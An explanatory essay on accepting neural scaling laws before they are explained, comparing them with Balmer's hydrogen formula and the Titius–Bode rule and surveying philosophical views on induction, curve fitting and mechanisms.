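# Accepting scaling laws and generalisation patterns in AI models before they are explained

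## Regularities in trained models and what it means to accept one

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training. Researchers have found such formulas for language models, image models and several other kinds of network, and developers use them to plan training runs before paying for them. Other regularities in trained models concern generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on material it did not train on. Researchers found most of these patterns through experiments rather than theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask why the error falls along the particular curve it does, and answer, "We still do not know." They compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which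 also described regularities before anyone could explain them.

### Training, loss and perplexity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Simon and colleagues describe training as having four ingredients: an architecture (the fixed form of the function), data, a measure of how well the network is doing, and a learning rule that repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to improve that measure. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

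A model could do well on its training text by memorising it, so developers test it on text kept out of training. Loss is the model's average prediction error on such held-out data. For a language model, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a snippet has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4, which means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. People in the field often use "loss" and "perplexity" for the same measurement. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

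The same arithmetic measures compression, and better prediction gives a shorter file. An ideal code uses one bit for a token of probability 1/2, two bits for one of 1/4 and three for one of 1/8, so the snippet takes six bits, or two per token.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to under 2.3. The test text was OpenAI's own codebase, and the numbers mean little without that detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that scores shift with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves the model fewer but harder predictions,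 so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse at predicting the text as a whole. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz noted a concern that the published series may not correct for it.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not capture what models learn in the later reinforcement learning phase, such as how to write code and solve science problems. It also does not directly measure performance on downstream tasks, which are tasks such as arithmetic or coding that people care about for their own sake.

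### A power law with a floor

Most scaling laws have this shape:

L(x) = E + A·x^(−a)

L is the loss and x is whatever the developer increases: parameters, tokens of training data or arithmetic operations. The exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as x grows. A sets the size of the part of the loss that shrinks as x grows, and its value depends on the units of x. E is the floor, the loss that remains however large x becomes. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) uses different symbols for the same curve and calls the floor an irreducible error term.

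If E = 1.5, A = 2 and a = 0.3, the loss is about 3.5, 2.5, 2.0, 1.75 and 1.63 when x is 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each tenfold increase in x nearly halves the distance between the loss and its floor of 1.5, because 10^0.3 is very nearly 2. The absolute gains shrink, and the loss never falls below 1.5 however large x becomes.

Without a floor (E = 0), taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − a·log x, a straight line with slope −a. This is why a pure power law looks straight when both axes are logarithmic. With a floor, the curve is no longer straight, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into two terms. The slope on log-log axes becomes −a·(L − E)/L. In the example it starts near −0.17 at x = 1 and shrinks to about −0.02 by x = 10,000, so the curve flattens towards horizontal. Plotting log(L − E) instead gives a straight line again, but that requires knowing E, and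 usually nobody does. OpenAI lists an "unknown floor" among the drawbacks of perplexity as a metric. A loss of zero is out of reach because text is partly unpredictable, but no one has measured how unpredictable it is.

The fitted constant E does not always equal the irreducible loss, the level below which loss cannot fall because the data are partly unpredictable. If x is model size and the amount of data is fixed, E also includes the loss caused by limited data, so a larger dataset would lower E.

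Any scaling law describes only part of the curve, and this formula also fails as x approaches zero. There it predicts a loss that rises without bound, but a model that spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 11.5.

### Generalisation regularities

Lavie and colleagues define generalisation as accurate prediction on new data from the same source as the training data. This section uses the term more broadly, so a generalisation regularity is a repeatable pattern in how trained models behave on data or tasks they were not trained on, whether or not those resemble the training data. One example is double descent, in which a model's error on new data can fall, rise, and then fall again as the number of parameters increases.

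Such patterns matter partly because existing theory often cannot specify in advance the conditions under which a network will generalise or stay reliable. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts this among the field's main weaknesses. Researchers rely instead on reproducibility, treating a pattern as stable if it keeps turning up.

### Two things called mechanistic explanation

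Simon and colleagues think neural networks are hard to explain because they are complex. They stress that nothing in the learning process is hidden, since people wrote the program and a researcher can record every parameter and update. But researchers can have the equations for billions of interacting parameters and still not know why the loss should follow a simple curve.

An explanation could come from the parts inside a trained model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features (internal signals that represent something, such as a topic or a grammatical role) and circuits (groups of components that together perform a step of computation). To explain how a model does arithmetic, they would identify the components that add the digits and show that disabling them makes the model get sums wrong.

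An explanation could also come from the statistics of the data and the training process, without referring to what any particular component does. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. From these measurements they derived a formula, with no free parameters, for the exponent that governs how loss falls with more data. It closely matched what they observed when they trained GPT-2 and LLaMA style models from scratch on two collections of text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses theorems instead. It starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency falls as a power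 of its rank, and derives neural scaling by way of Heaps' law on how vocabulary grows with the length of a text and Hilberg's law on long-range dependence in language.

Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and the study of training dynamics to physics. The comparison is apt at least in that the two kinds of account answer different questions. A complete map of one model's circuits might not explain the scaling exponent, and someone could derive the exponent without learning how the model does addition. "Mechanistic explanation" covers both kinds of account here, but anyone claiming that a regularity has or lacks a mechanism needs to specify which kind they mean.

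### Four ways to accept a regularity

Accepting a claim here means relying on it for stated purposes, without necessarily believing it true everywhere. Two people who accept a scaling law may rely on it for very different things, so it helps to distinguish four uses.

Someone who accepts a law as **a summary of past runs** holds only that the formula describes measurements already made. This needs only careful measurements on the same text with the same tokens, and a formula that passes close to the points. Even this limited claim can be wrong. Lavie and colleagues warn that the functional form of scaling laws may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

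In a **near forecast**, the developer uses the formula to predict the next run of the same kind. A good fit to old runs is no longer enough, because a formula with enough adjustable constants will fit almost anything. The developer also needs successful predictions of runs that weren't used in the fit, and some reason to think the next run resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. Until the mechanism is known, nobody has a full list of what matters, so developers usually hold the whole training recipe fixed as a precaution.

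Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, did this with a family of models named Delphi. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team's forecast, recorded in advance, came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and used about 10^23 operations. The forecast took 300 times less computation than the run. It extrapolated far in scale, but the training recipe did not change. The model card also gives scope conditions, the conditions under which the team has shown the regularity to hold: a mostly English web mixture, pretraining only, and a balance of model size and data that makes the best use of computation.

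Some such forecasts are less accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) scored predictions for another large Marin run, including those of the project's official law, which has a loss floor of 1.5. The law was off by an average of 0.058 over 14 later measurements, the last of which showed a loss of 2.25. A machine-learned forecaster (TabPFN) given data from the same smaller runs was off by 0.079, and one also given the first few measurements of the large run was off by 0.022. The run crashed about 15% of the way through, so the forecasts for its end remain untested.

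**A far extrapolation.** Extrapolation means using a regularity outside the range or setting in which people observed it, and it comes in degrees. Formulas that agree inside the tested range can diverge far beyond it. For example, the curve from earlier (floor 1.5, A = 2, exponent 0.3) and one with floor 1.3, A = 2.2 and exponent 0.25 never differ by more than about 0.04 between x = 1 and x = 100, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. The gap is 0.11 at x = 10,000 and 0.16 at a million, and it approaches 0.2 as x keeps growing. Successful forecasts near the tested range may therefore not show which curve is right.

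Ordinary error bars do not cover this risk because they assume the curve has the right form. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi write that developers routinely predict loss beyond existing runs to guide decisions costing hundreds of millions of dollars. They show in a simulation that standard confidence intervals are too narrow for such predictions. A far extrapolation therefore needs support for the shape of the curve as well as for its fit. That support might come from a much longer tested range, the failure of rival formulas, or theory.

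The extreme case is to rely on the floor itself, the loss that a fitted law predicts for an infinitely large model trained on the same data. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to train when text is scarce and computation is not. They tuned a recipe so that loss fell steadily with parameter count, then judged it by the floor of its fitted law. The two curves above differ most in their floors.

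The most demanding use treats the regularity as **an invariance**, a law that supports claims about what would happen under changed conditions, such as if the developer doubled the data without changing the model or switched to another architecture. A relation is invariant to the extent that it continues to hold when someone deliberately changes the quantities in it or the background conditions. Increasing x is only one such change, and even a thousand runs of one recipe over a wide range of x may contain no information about the others.

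*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with fitting scaling laws to runs that all use the same number of training tokens per parameter, as many researchers do. Suppose the reducible loss (the loss above the floor) is A/N^a + B/D^a, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the two exponents are equal (in practice they are often close). If D is always k times N, this simplifies to (A + B/k^a)/N^a, so the runs determine the sum in the brackets but not A and B separately. B could be zero, in which case more data alone would not reduce the loss, or A could be zero, in which case doubling the data would remove 19% of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.3. Both possibilities fit every past run equally well and give the same forecast for the next run at the same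 ratio, so only runs at other ratios can distinguish them.

*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveys more than 50 studies and concludes that scaling laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies. Lavie and colleagues note that the exponents may also depend on how developers preprocess the data.

The question is how far up this ladder success in observation and prediction can take someone. Such success may justify accepting an unexplained regularity only for some uses or over a limited range. Philosophers of science dispute whether going beyond a certain point requires a mechanism. Anyone who accepts a regularity also needs to know what should make them revise it, such as a missed forecast, a better-fitting formula, a change in the training recipe, or an explanation that implies different limits. Scientists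 faced versions of this problem long before neural networks, and some of their formulas proved right while others that fitted just as well proved wrong.

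## Balmer's formula and the Titius–Bode rule: older laws accepted before they were explained

In 1885 Johann Jacob Balmer published a short formula for the few sharp wavelengths at which hydrogen glows when an electric current passes through it. The Titius–Bode rule is a short formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, which grow in a roughly regular way. People found both formulas by trial, with no idea what produced the numbers, and both then matched observations that had not been used to make them. Physicists still use Balmer's formula, but the Titius–Bode rule lost its standing as a law after 1846, when astronomers found Neptune far from where the rule would put it.

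### Balmer's formula

Spectroscopists call the wavelengths lines, because each one shows up as a thin line on a photographic plate. Ångström had measured four of hydrogen's lines very exactly. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, looked for a number that would turn all four into simple fractions. With 364.56 nanometres (billionths of a metre) as the common factor, the lines came out at 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of it. The fractions look unrelated until one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. The numerators are then the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator:

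wavelength = B·n²/(n² − 4), with B = 364.56 nm and n = 3, 4, 5, ...

For n = 3, the formula gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.208 nm, and Ångström had measured 656.210 nm. For n = 4, it gives 486.080 nm, and the measured value was 486.074 nm. The largest discrepancy among the four lines was about one part in 40,000, which Balmer thought was very likely within measurement error.

For n = 7 the formula gives a line at 396.965 nm. Balmer knew of no such line, and supposed that either the temperature was wrong for producing it or the formula did not hold generally. A colleague, Professor Hagenbach, then told him that Vogel and Huggins had measured more lines in the violet and ultraviolet, some of them in the light of white stars. Vogel had measured this one at 396.9 nm. The measured wavelengths of the next four lines, for n = 8 to 11, were also within 0.1% of the formula's values, though always slightly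 lower. Balmer listed wavelengths up to n = 17 and wrote that only observation could show whether the formula held that far. By the time Niels Bohr published *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913), astronomers had observed 33 lines of the series.

### The Titius–Bode rule

Johann Daniel Titius put the rule into his 1766 translation of a book on nature, and the astronomer Johann Elert Bode repeated it in 1772. In modern notation, the rule gives a planet's distance from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3·2^k astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance. This gives 2.8 AU for k = 3, 19.6 AU for k = 6 and 38.8 AU for k = 7. The measured distances below come from an old astronomy handbook by Chambers.

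| Body | k | Rule (AU) | Measured (AU) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 | +5% |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.18 | +2% |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.04 | +29% |

Titius knew of only six planets, Mercury to Saturn, and none of them filled the place at k = 3. He asked, "But should the Lord Architect have left that space empty?" and suggested that undiscovered moons of Mars occupied it.

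William Herschel found Uranus in 1781 while examining double stars. According to MacTutor's *The Missing Planet*, many who had thought the Titius–Bode rule a coincidence changed their minds when they saw how well the new planet fitted it. Franz Xaver von Zach was so sure of a planet between Mars and Jupiter that by 1785 he had calculated an orbit for it, 2.82 AU from the Sun, and left the figures with other astronomers in sealed envelopes. Years of searching found nothing, and in 1800 Zach founded a society of 24 astronomers who would each search part of the zodiac. Giuseppe Piazzi was on the list, but his invitation had not been sent when he first saw Ceres on 1 January 1801, during routine work on a star catalogue. Krommydas and Scardigli (2023), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, write that Piazzi found it by following the rule,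 but MacTutor's more detailed account describes the discovery as an accident.

In March 1802 Olbers found a second small body, Pallas, at roughly the same distance, so the gap did not hold the single planet Zach had expected. The rule kept its prestige until the discovery of Neptune, for which its error was about six times its largest previous error.

### Planets of other stars

Later astronomers kept the idea of regular spacing but dropped Titius's numbers. In the generalised rule, each planet's orbital period is a fixed multiple of that of the next planet inward. The starting period and the multiple vary between systems, so astronomers fit both to each system. In 2013, Bovaird and Lineweaver used this version to predict 141 undiscovered planets in 68 systems, some in gaps between known planets and others beyond the outermost one.

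Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched for 97 of these predicted planets in 56 systems. They used three and a half years of data from the Kepler space telescope, which detects a planet by the dip in its star's light when it passes in front. They found five candidates near the predicted periods and one that nobody had predicted. Adding the unpredicted candidate made its system fit the rule much less well.

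Such a search would miss many real planets because they are too small or never cross their star as seen from Earth. Huang and Bakos allowed for both effects and still expected about 15 detections, or 10 under a different assumption about the number of small planets. They found five. The rule failed worst in eight systems that already looked nearly full but fitted it badly. It predicted 20 more planets there, of which about four should have been detectable, and the search found none. *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* (2014), by the team that made the predictions, replied that choosing planets likely to cross their star should roughly triple the detection rate. That would make a search more efficient, but Huang and Bakos had already allowed for planets that do not cross.

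Other tests supported the rule. In *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications*, Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020) fitted the rule to four planets in each of 27 systems, adding empty places where these improved the fit, then checked it against each system's other planets. They counted 21 systems as successes, with an average error of about 10%, whereas most randomly generated systems failed. But they accepted errors of up to 32%. If each predicted period is at most twice the one before, margins that wide cover nearly every period a planet could have.

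Krommydas and Scardigli measured fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, and found values of at least 0.95 in 25 of 32 planetary systems. But random systems averaged about 0.90, because distance always rises when planets are numbered from the inside outwards. The Solar System had an R² of 0.993, even though the constants used put Uranus at 15.7 AU, 18% too close to the Sun.

Planets seem to be more regularly spaced than chance would produce. *Evolution of Mean Orbital Spacing in Planetary and Satellite Systems* (2026) also rejects chance as the explanation, but gives each system its own ratio. One explanation, which Krommydas and Scardigli attribute to Hayes and Tremaine, is that stable systems tend to have regular spacing. That would explain the loose pattern without treating the numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 2 as special.

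### Telling them apart without an explanation

The two laws differed most plainly in precision. Balmer's formula agreed with the best measurements to about the limit of their accuracy. The Titius–Bode rule was at best an approximation even when Titius wrote it down. It missed Mars and Saturn by 5%, an error that better telescopes could not have removed. On a scale where the Earth is at 10, David Gregory's textbook of 1702 already had Mars at 15 and Saturn at 95, and the rule gives 16 and 100.

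The rule also required nearly as many choices as the six planetary distances it had to fit. Titius was free to choose the numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 2, and he made two further allowances by leaving one place vacant and giving Mercury an exponent of minus infinity, as *Bode's Law and the Missing Planet* explains. With the next exponent in the sequence, k = −1, the rule would put Mercury at 0.55 AU, but its actual distance is 0.39 AU. The Linda Hall Library notes that few people thought much of the rule at first, since it is usually possible to find a series that fits six numbers. Hegel made a similar complaint in a dissertation, which Ashworth, in *Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel*, reads as arguing that arbitrary progressions of numbers do not reliably predict anything.

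Having many systems to fit gives a similar kind of freedom. Kepler tried to explain the planets' distances by nesting the five regular solids. *Kepler's Platonic Model and Its Application to Exoplanetary Systems* (2025) reports that several exoplanet systems match this scheme better than the Solar System does, and counts that in the scheme's favour. The more likely explanation is that, among enough systems, a few will match almost any scheme by chance.

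Balmer also had some freedom, because he searched for fractions that fit. But only 140 fractions between 1 and 2 have denominators of 21 or less, so a random number in that range has about a 1% chance of lying within one part in 40,000 of one of them. One line fixes B, and the other three must then each fall that close to a fraction. Even if Balmer had tried all 140 fractions for the first line, the odds against the other three all matching by chance would have been thousands to one, before considering that the fractions form a single pattern.

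Correct predictions of new cases did much less to distinguish Balmer's formula from the Titius–Bode rule. Uranus and Ceres both fitted the Titius–Bode rule, and Herschel, at least, had not been looking for a planet when he found Uranus. But the chance of a lucky match is easy to estimate, because each place in the rule is about twice as far out as the last. A planet placed at random on a logarithmic scale of distance would land within 2% of some place about one time in 16. Two such matches were a fair reason to spend observing time on a search, as Zach did, but only weak evidence for a law of planetary distances. Balmer's formula matched five lines beyond the original four almost at once, and two dozen more by 1913. Each of the later matches is a weaker test, because the lines crowd together as they approach 364.56 nm, but together they are very unlikely to be luck.

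Both formulas also spread to other systems, in different ways. The moons of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus show regular spacing too, but the ratio between neighbouring distances is about 1.73 for Jupiter's moons, 1.60 for Saturn's and 1.47 for those of Uranus. In spectra, a constant carried over. If one rewrites Balmer's formula for frequency, which is the speed of light divided by wavelength, it becomes

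frequency = R·(1/2² − 1/n²), with R = 3.29 × 10^15 per second.

Rydberg found formulas for the lines of other elements that need extra constants for each element but share the same R.

Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* describes a further success. In 1908 Walther Ritz proposed that adding or subtracting the frequencies of certain known spectral lines would give the frequencies of new ones. Subtracting the frequency of hydrogen's n = 3 line from that of its n = 4 line gives R·(1/3² − 1/4²), an infrared line with a wavelength of about 1,875 nm. Paschen wrote to Ritz that he had observed this line.

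Balmer had tried to predict such lines by replacing the 4 in the formula with other squares, but he kept B fixed. With 9 in place of 4, his version puts the first line at 833 nm, less than half the true wavelength. The formula worked for its own series but failed for the next one, and in 1885 only more observations could have shown this.

The Titius–Bode rule made some correct predictions, and its general pattern held loosely across different systems. But it lacked precision and economy, and its constants did not carry over from one system to another.

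### What Bohr's explanation added

Bohr assumed that hydrogen's single electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives off no light while it stays in one. The energy needed to pull the electron out of orbit n is proportional to 1/n². When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom emits light with a frequency equal to the lost energy divided by Planck's constant. A drop from orbit n to orbit 2 therefore gives a frequency proportional to 1/2² − 1/n². The 4 in Balmer's formula, which he had found by manipulating fractions, is the square of the lower orbit's number.

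The theory also gives the constant:

R = 2π²me⁴/h³

where m and e are the electron's mass and charge. Physicists had measured all three quantities in other ways, and they gave Bohr 3.1 × 10^15 per second, against 3.290 × 10^15 from the spectrum. That is a miss of 6%, far worse than Balmer's own fit. It was still impressive, because Bohr had not adjusted anything to match the spectrum, and an error of 2% in h would be enough to cause it.

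Bohr's theory showed where to look for more lines. Electrons dropping to orbit 3 produce the series that includes Paschen's line. Bohr also expected series not yet observed, from drops to orbits 1, 4 and 5. Lyman reported the series for orbit 1 in 1914, and Brackett and Pfund found the first lines of the other two in 1922 and 1924.

Bohr's theory also explained why vacuum tubes in laboratories had shown only 12 lines of Balmer's series, far fewer than had been seen in the spectra of stars. In the theory, an orbit's diameter grows as n², so an atom with its electron in orbit 33 is about a thousand times as wide as one in orbit 1. Atoms that large can exist only in a very thin gas, and a thin gas must fill an enormous volume to shine brightly enough to see, so the lines missing from laboratory spectra were not evidence against Balmer's formula.

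Pickering found a series of lines in the star ζ Puppis that fits Balmer's formula if n can also be a half-number such as 2.5 or 3.5. Bohr recounted in *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913) that physicists had credited the lines to hydrogen because of this resemblance. He correctly assigned them to helium that has lost one of its two electrons. Helium's nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which makes the constant R four times as large. Since 4R·(1/4² − 1/n²) equals R·(1/2² − 1/(n/2)²), odd values of n produce the half-numbers.

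Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio of the two constants was 4.0016, not 4. According to AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground*, Bohr replied that his first calculation had treated the nucleus as fixed, but the nucleus and the electron both move around their common centre of mass. He therefore replaced the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Hydrogen's lighter nucleus moves more, so this correction reduces its constant more, and the ratio becomes 4.00163. When Einstein heard of the agreement, he said, "The theory of Bohr must then be right."

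Bohr's theory was partly wrong, and physicists replaced its orbits with quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s. Balmer's formula needed only small corrections, such as a correction for the splitting of each line into several very close together.

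## Does extrapolation need a mechanism? The main philosophical positions

Physicists used Balmer's formula for 28 years before Bohr explained it, and astronomers trusted the Titius–Bode rule for decades before they found that Neptune didn't fit it. Philosophers disagree about what justifies extending a pattern beyond observed cases, and in particular about whether doing so requires knowing what produces the pattern.

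### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume asked what justifies any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Such an inference assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because we can imagine without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. It is also circular to argue that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, since that argument already relies on the assumption. Hume concluded that people make these inferences out of habit.

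A common objection to Hume's argument is that it counts equally against every prediction, so it gives no reason to trust Balmer's formula over the Titius–Bode rule. Knowing the mechanism doesn't avoid the problem, since Bohr's theory predicts next year's spectra only if electrons go on behaving as they have. Hume could accept both points. He was asking what justifies induction in general, and he still thought that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence.

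Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raised a problem that bears on the choice between patterns. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they conflict about emeralds first examined after t.

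The same trick works on a scaling law. A formula can equal the fitted power law up to the largest model trained so far and stay constant beyond it. This formula fits every past run exactly as well as the original does.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived just because its definition includes a date, since which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. He defined "bleen" like "grue" but with the colours swapped. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a date, because a green thing is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. His own solution was that people should project "entrenched" terms, meaning those they have often projected before. Critics object that a habit of speech is a poor guide to nature. The solution is also little help in a young field, because researchers have been plotting the logarithm of loss against the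 logarithm of computation for far less time than people have been sorting things by colour.

### The curve-fitting problem

Most scientists would reject the formula that suddenly goes flat as needlessly complicated. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994) used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to try to explain why simplicity should matter to prediction.

Measurements contain random error. A formula with many adjustable constants can fit the errors in one set of measurements, so it will predict new measurements less well than its fit suggests. Akaike estimated the difference as the number of adjustable constants, which he subtracted from the log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve (the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the data). The formula with the highest resulting score should predict best, so an extra constant is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood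 by more than 1.

Suppose the true loss curve is 1.7 + 2x^(−0.3), which has a floor of 1.7. The pure power law 3.7·x^(−0.113) gives the same values at x = 1 and x = 100.

| x | Curve with a floor | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 1.83 | 1.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 0.78 |

The curves differ by about 6% at x = 10 and by more than a factor of two at x = 1,000,000. Suppose a developer makes three runs, at x = 1, 10 and 100, and all three land exactly on the true curve. If the developer knows that measurements are typically off by 1%, adding a floor raises the log-likelihood by about 10, and Akaike's criterion favours the floor. If measurements are typically off by 5%, adding a floor raises it by only 0.4, and the criterion favours the pure power law, whose prediction at x = 1,000,000 is less than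 half the true loss.

Choosing the simpler formula in the noisy case is not an error by Akaike's standard. Forster and Sober meant accuracy on new data from the same source, and the simpler formula would do about as well on fresh measurements at the same three sizes. Forster acknowledged the gap in a 2000 paper, which argued that errors of extrapolation differ from errors in estimating constants and that the standard criteria mainly address the latter. A run at x = 1,000 would probably show which formula is right, because the curves are 13% apart there. But a developer who wants to forecast that run before paying for it cannot use its result to choose the formula.

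Forster and Sober also raised a difficulty for their own proposal. After fitting the three constants, the developer could declare the result, 1.7 + 2x^(−0.3), to be a separate formula with no adjustable constants. It fits equally well and receives no penalty, so it scores better than the general formula it came from. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* answers that weighing fit against simplicity works only among models that someone has a positive reason to consider, independently of the current data. This requirement rules out the developer's move, but weighing fit against simplicity cannot itself provide the reason to consider a model.

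### Norton's material theory

John Norton thinks such reasons come from facts about the subject matter. In his material theory of induction, facts specific to each domain determine which inductive inferences are good there, and no universal set of rules covers them all. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, it is reasonable to conclude that all bismuth does. It would be foolish to infer that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples do, even though the inference has the same form. Bismuth is a chemical element, and pure samples of an element generally share a melting point, but "wax" covers many different mixtures.

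In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, Norton argues that a good appeal to simplicity in curve fitting is really an appeal to background facts. If a signal weakens because it spreads out in space, plotting the logarithm of its intensity against the logarithm of distance gives a straight line with a slope of −2. If a medium absorbs the signal, the line is straight when only the intensity is logarithmic. Each plot looks simple because the scientist chose axes that suit the process. Norton also simulated data from the line y = x and then replaced x with its inverse sine. Polynomials of four orders fitted the transformed data well between x = 0 and x = 0.9, but all failed immediately outside that range. So a straight line on log-log axes is evidence of a power law beyond the data only if there is reason to think those axes suit the way networks learn.

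Norton allows that almost any curve will do for interpolation. Engineers read the friction in a pipe from the Moody chart, a summary of many experiments on turbulent flow that nobody could derive from first principles. They usually need an answer within a few per cent, and many families of curves are that close to the truth between measured conditions, but engineers can't rely on this outside them.

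Another of Norton's examples involves no measurement error. The proportion of whole numbers up to x that are prime is close to 1/(log x − a), and for x between 10 and 100 the best value of a is 0.41. Adrien-Marie Legendre, who had much longer tables of primes, proposed 1.08366. Mathematicians later proved that the best value of a approaches 1 as x grows. Legendre's formula was an excellent summary of his tables, and more careful counting over the same range would not have corrected it.

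The licensing facts need support too. Chemists learned by induction that elements have uniform melting points, and that induction needed other facts to license it. *For universal rules, against induction* (Worrall, 2010) argues that Norton's local inductions are cogent only if they involve general principles, and that the need to justify those principles brings back the usual problem of induction. Worrall would rely instead on a sophisticated form of hypothetico-deduction, in which scientists derive consequences from a hypothesis and test them. *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules* (Kelly, 2010) distinguishes describing how scientists reason from showing that they reason well, and the material theory could do the first without doing the second.

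Norton replies that if the theory fails to stop the regress, it does no worse than any rival. He also thinks Hume's problem arises only for people who treat induction as following rules, since they then need a rule to justify each rule. This may not satisfy a sceptic, but a developer planning a training run does not have to answer the sceptic. The developer does have to find the relevant fact, which need not be a mechanism. Chemists, for example, could rely on the uniformity of elements long before anyone could explain melting.

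### Mechanisms in medicine

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson (2007) defended a stricter standard for causal claims in medicine. They argued that establishing such a claim normally takes evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism links them. On their view, both are needed because a correlation might come from a shared cause, and another process might cancel out a mechanism's effect. Defenders of the thesis often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in Vienna in 1847 that deaths from childbed fever fell sharply when doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime. Many doctors rejected his conclusion until germ theory supplied a mechanism.

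Semmelweis was right, though, and people died because of the delay. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so cardiologists prescribed drugs that suppress them. When a large American trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

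Defenders reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full account of it, and that the heart trial supports their demand for both kinds of evidence. The reply works, but it makes the requirement much easier to meet. Developers choose the size of a model and the amount of data, and they know that training connects these to the loss. Under this weaker requirement, hardly anyone would doubt that more data lowers the loss, but it remains open how much it does so and how far the effect continues.

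Daniel Steel's book on extrapolation, *Across the Boundaries* (2008), describes a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. Toxicologists test chemicals on animals to learn how those chemicals affect people. To justify the inference, they need to know that the relevant mechanism is similar in both. But if they already knew the human mechanism that well, they would not need the animal tests.

Steel's solution is to learn the mechanism thoroughly in the animal and then compare animal and human only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Comparing a late stage is especially useful, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. Mice neutralise the harmful form of the poison much faster than rats do, and human livers are more like rat livers in this respect. Toxicologists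 could therefore choose the rat as the better guide without a complete account of the disease in humans.

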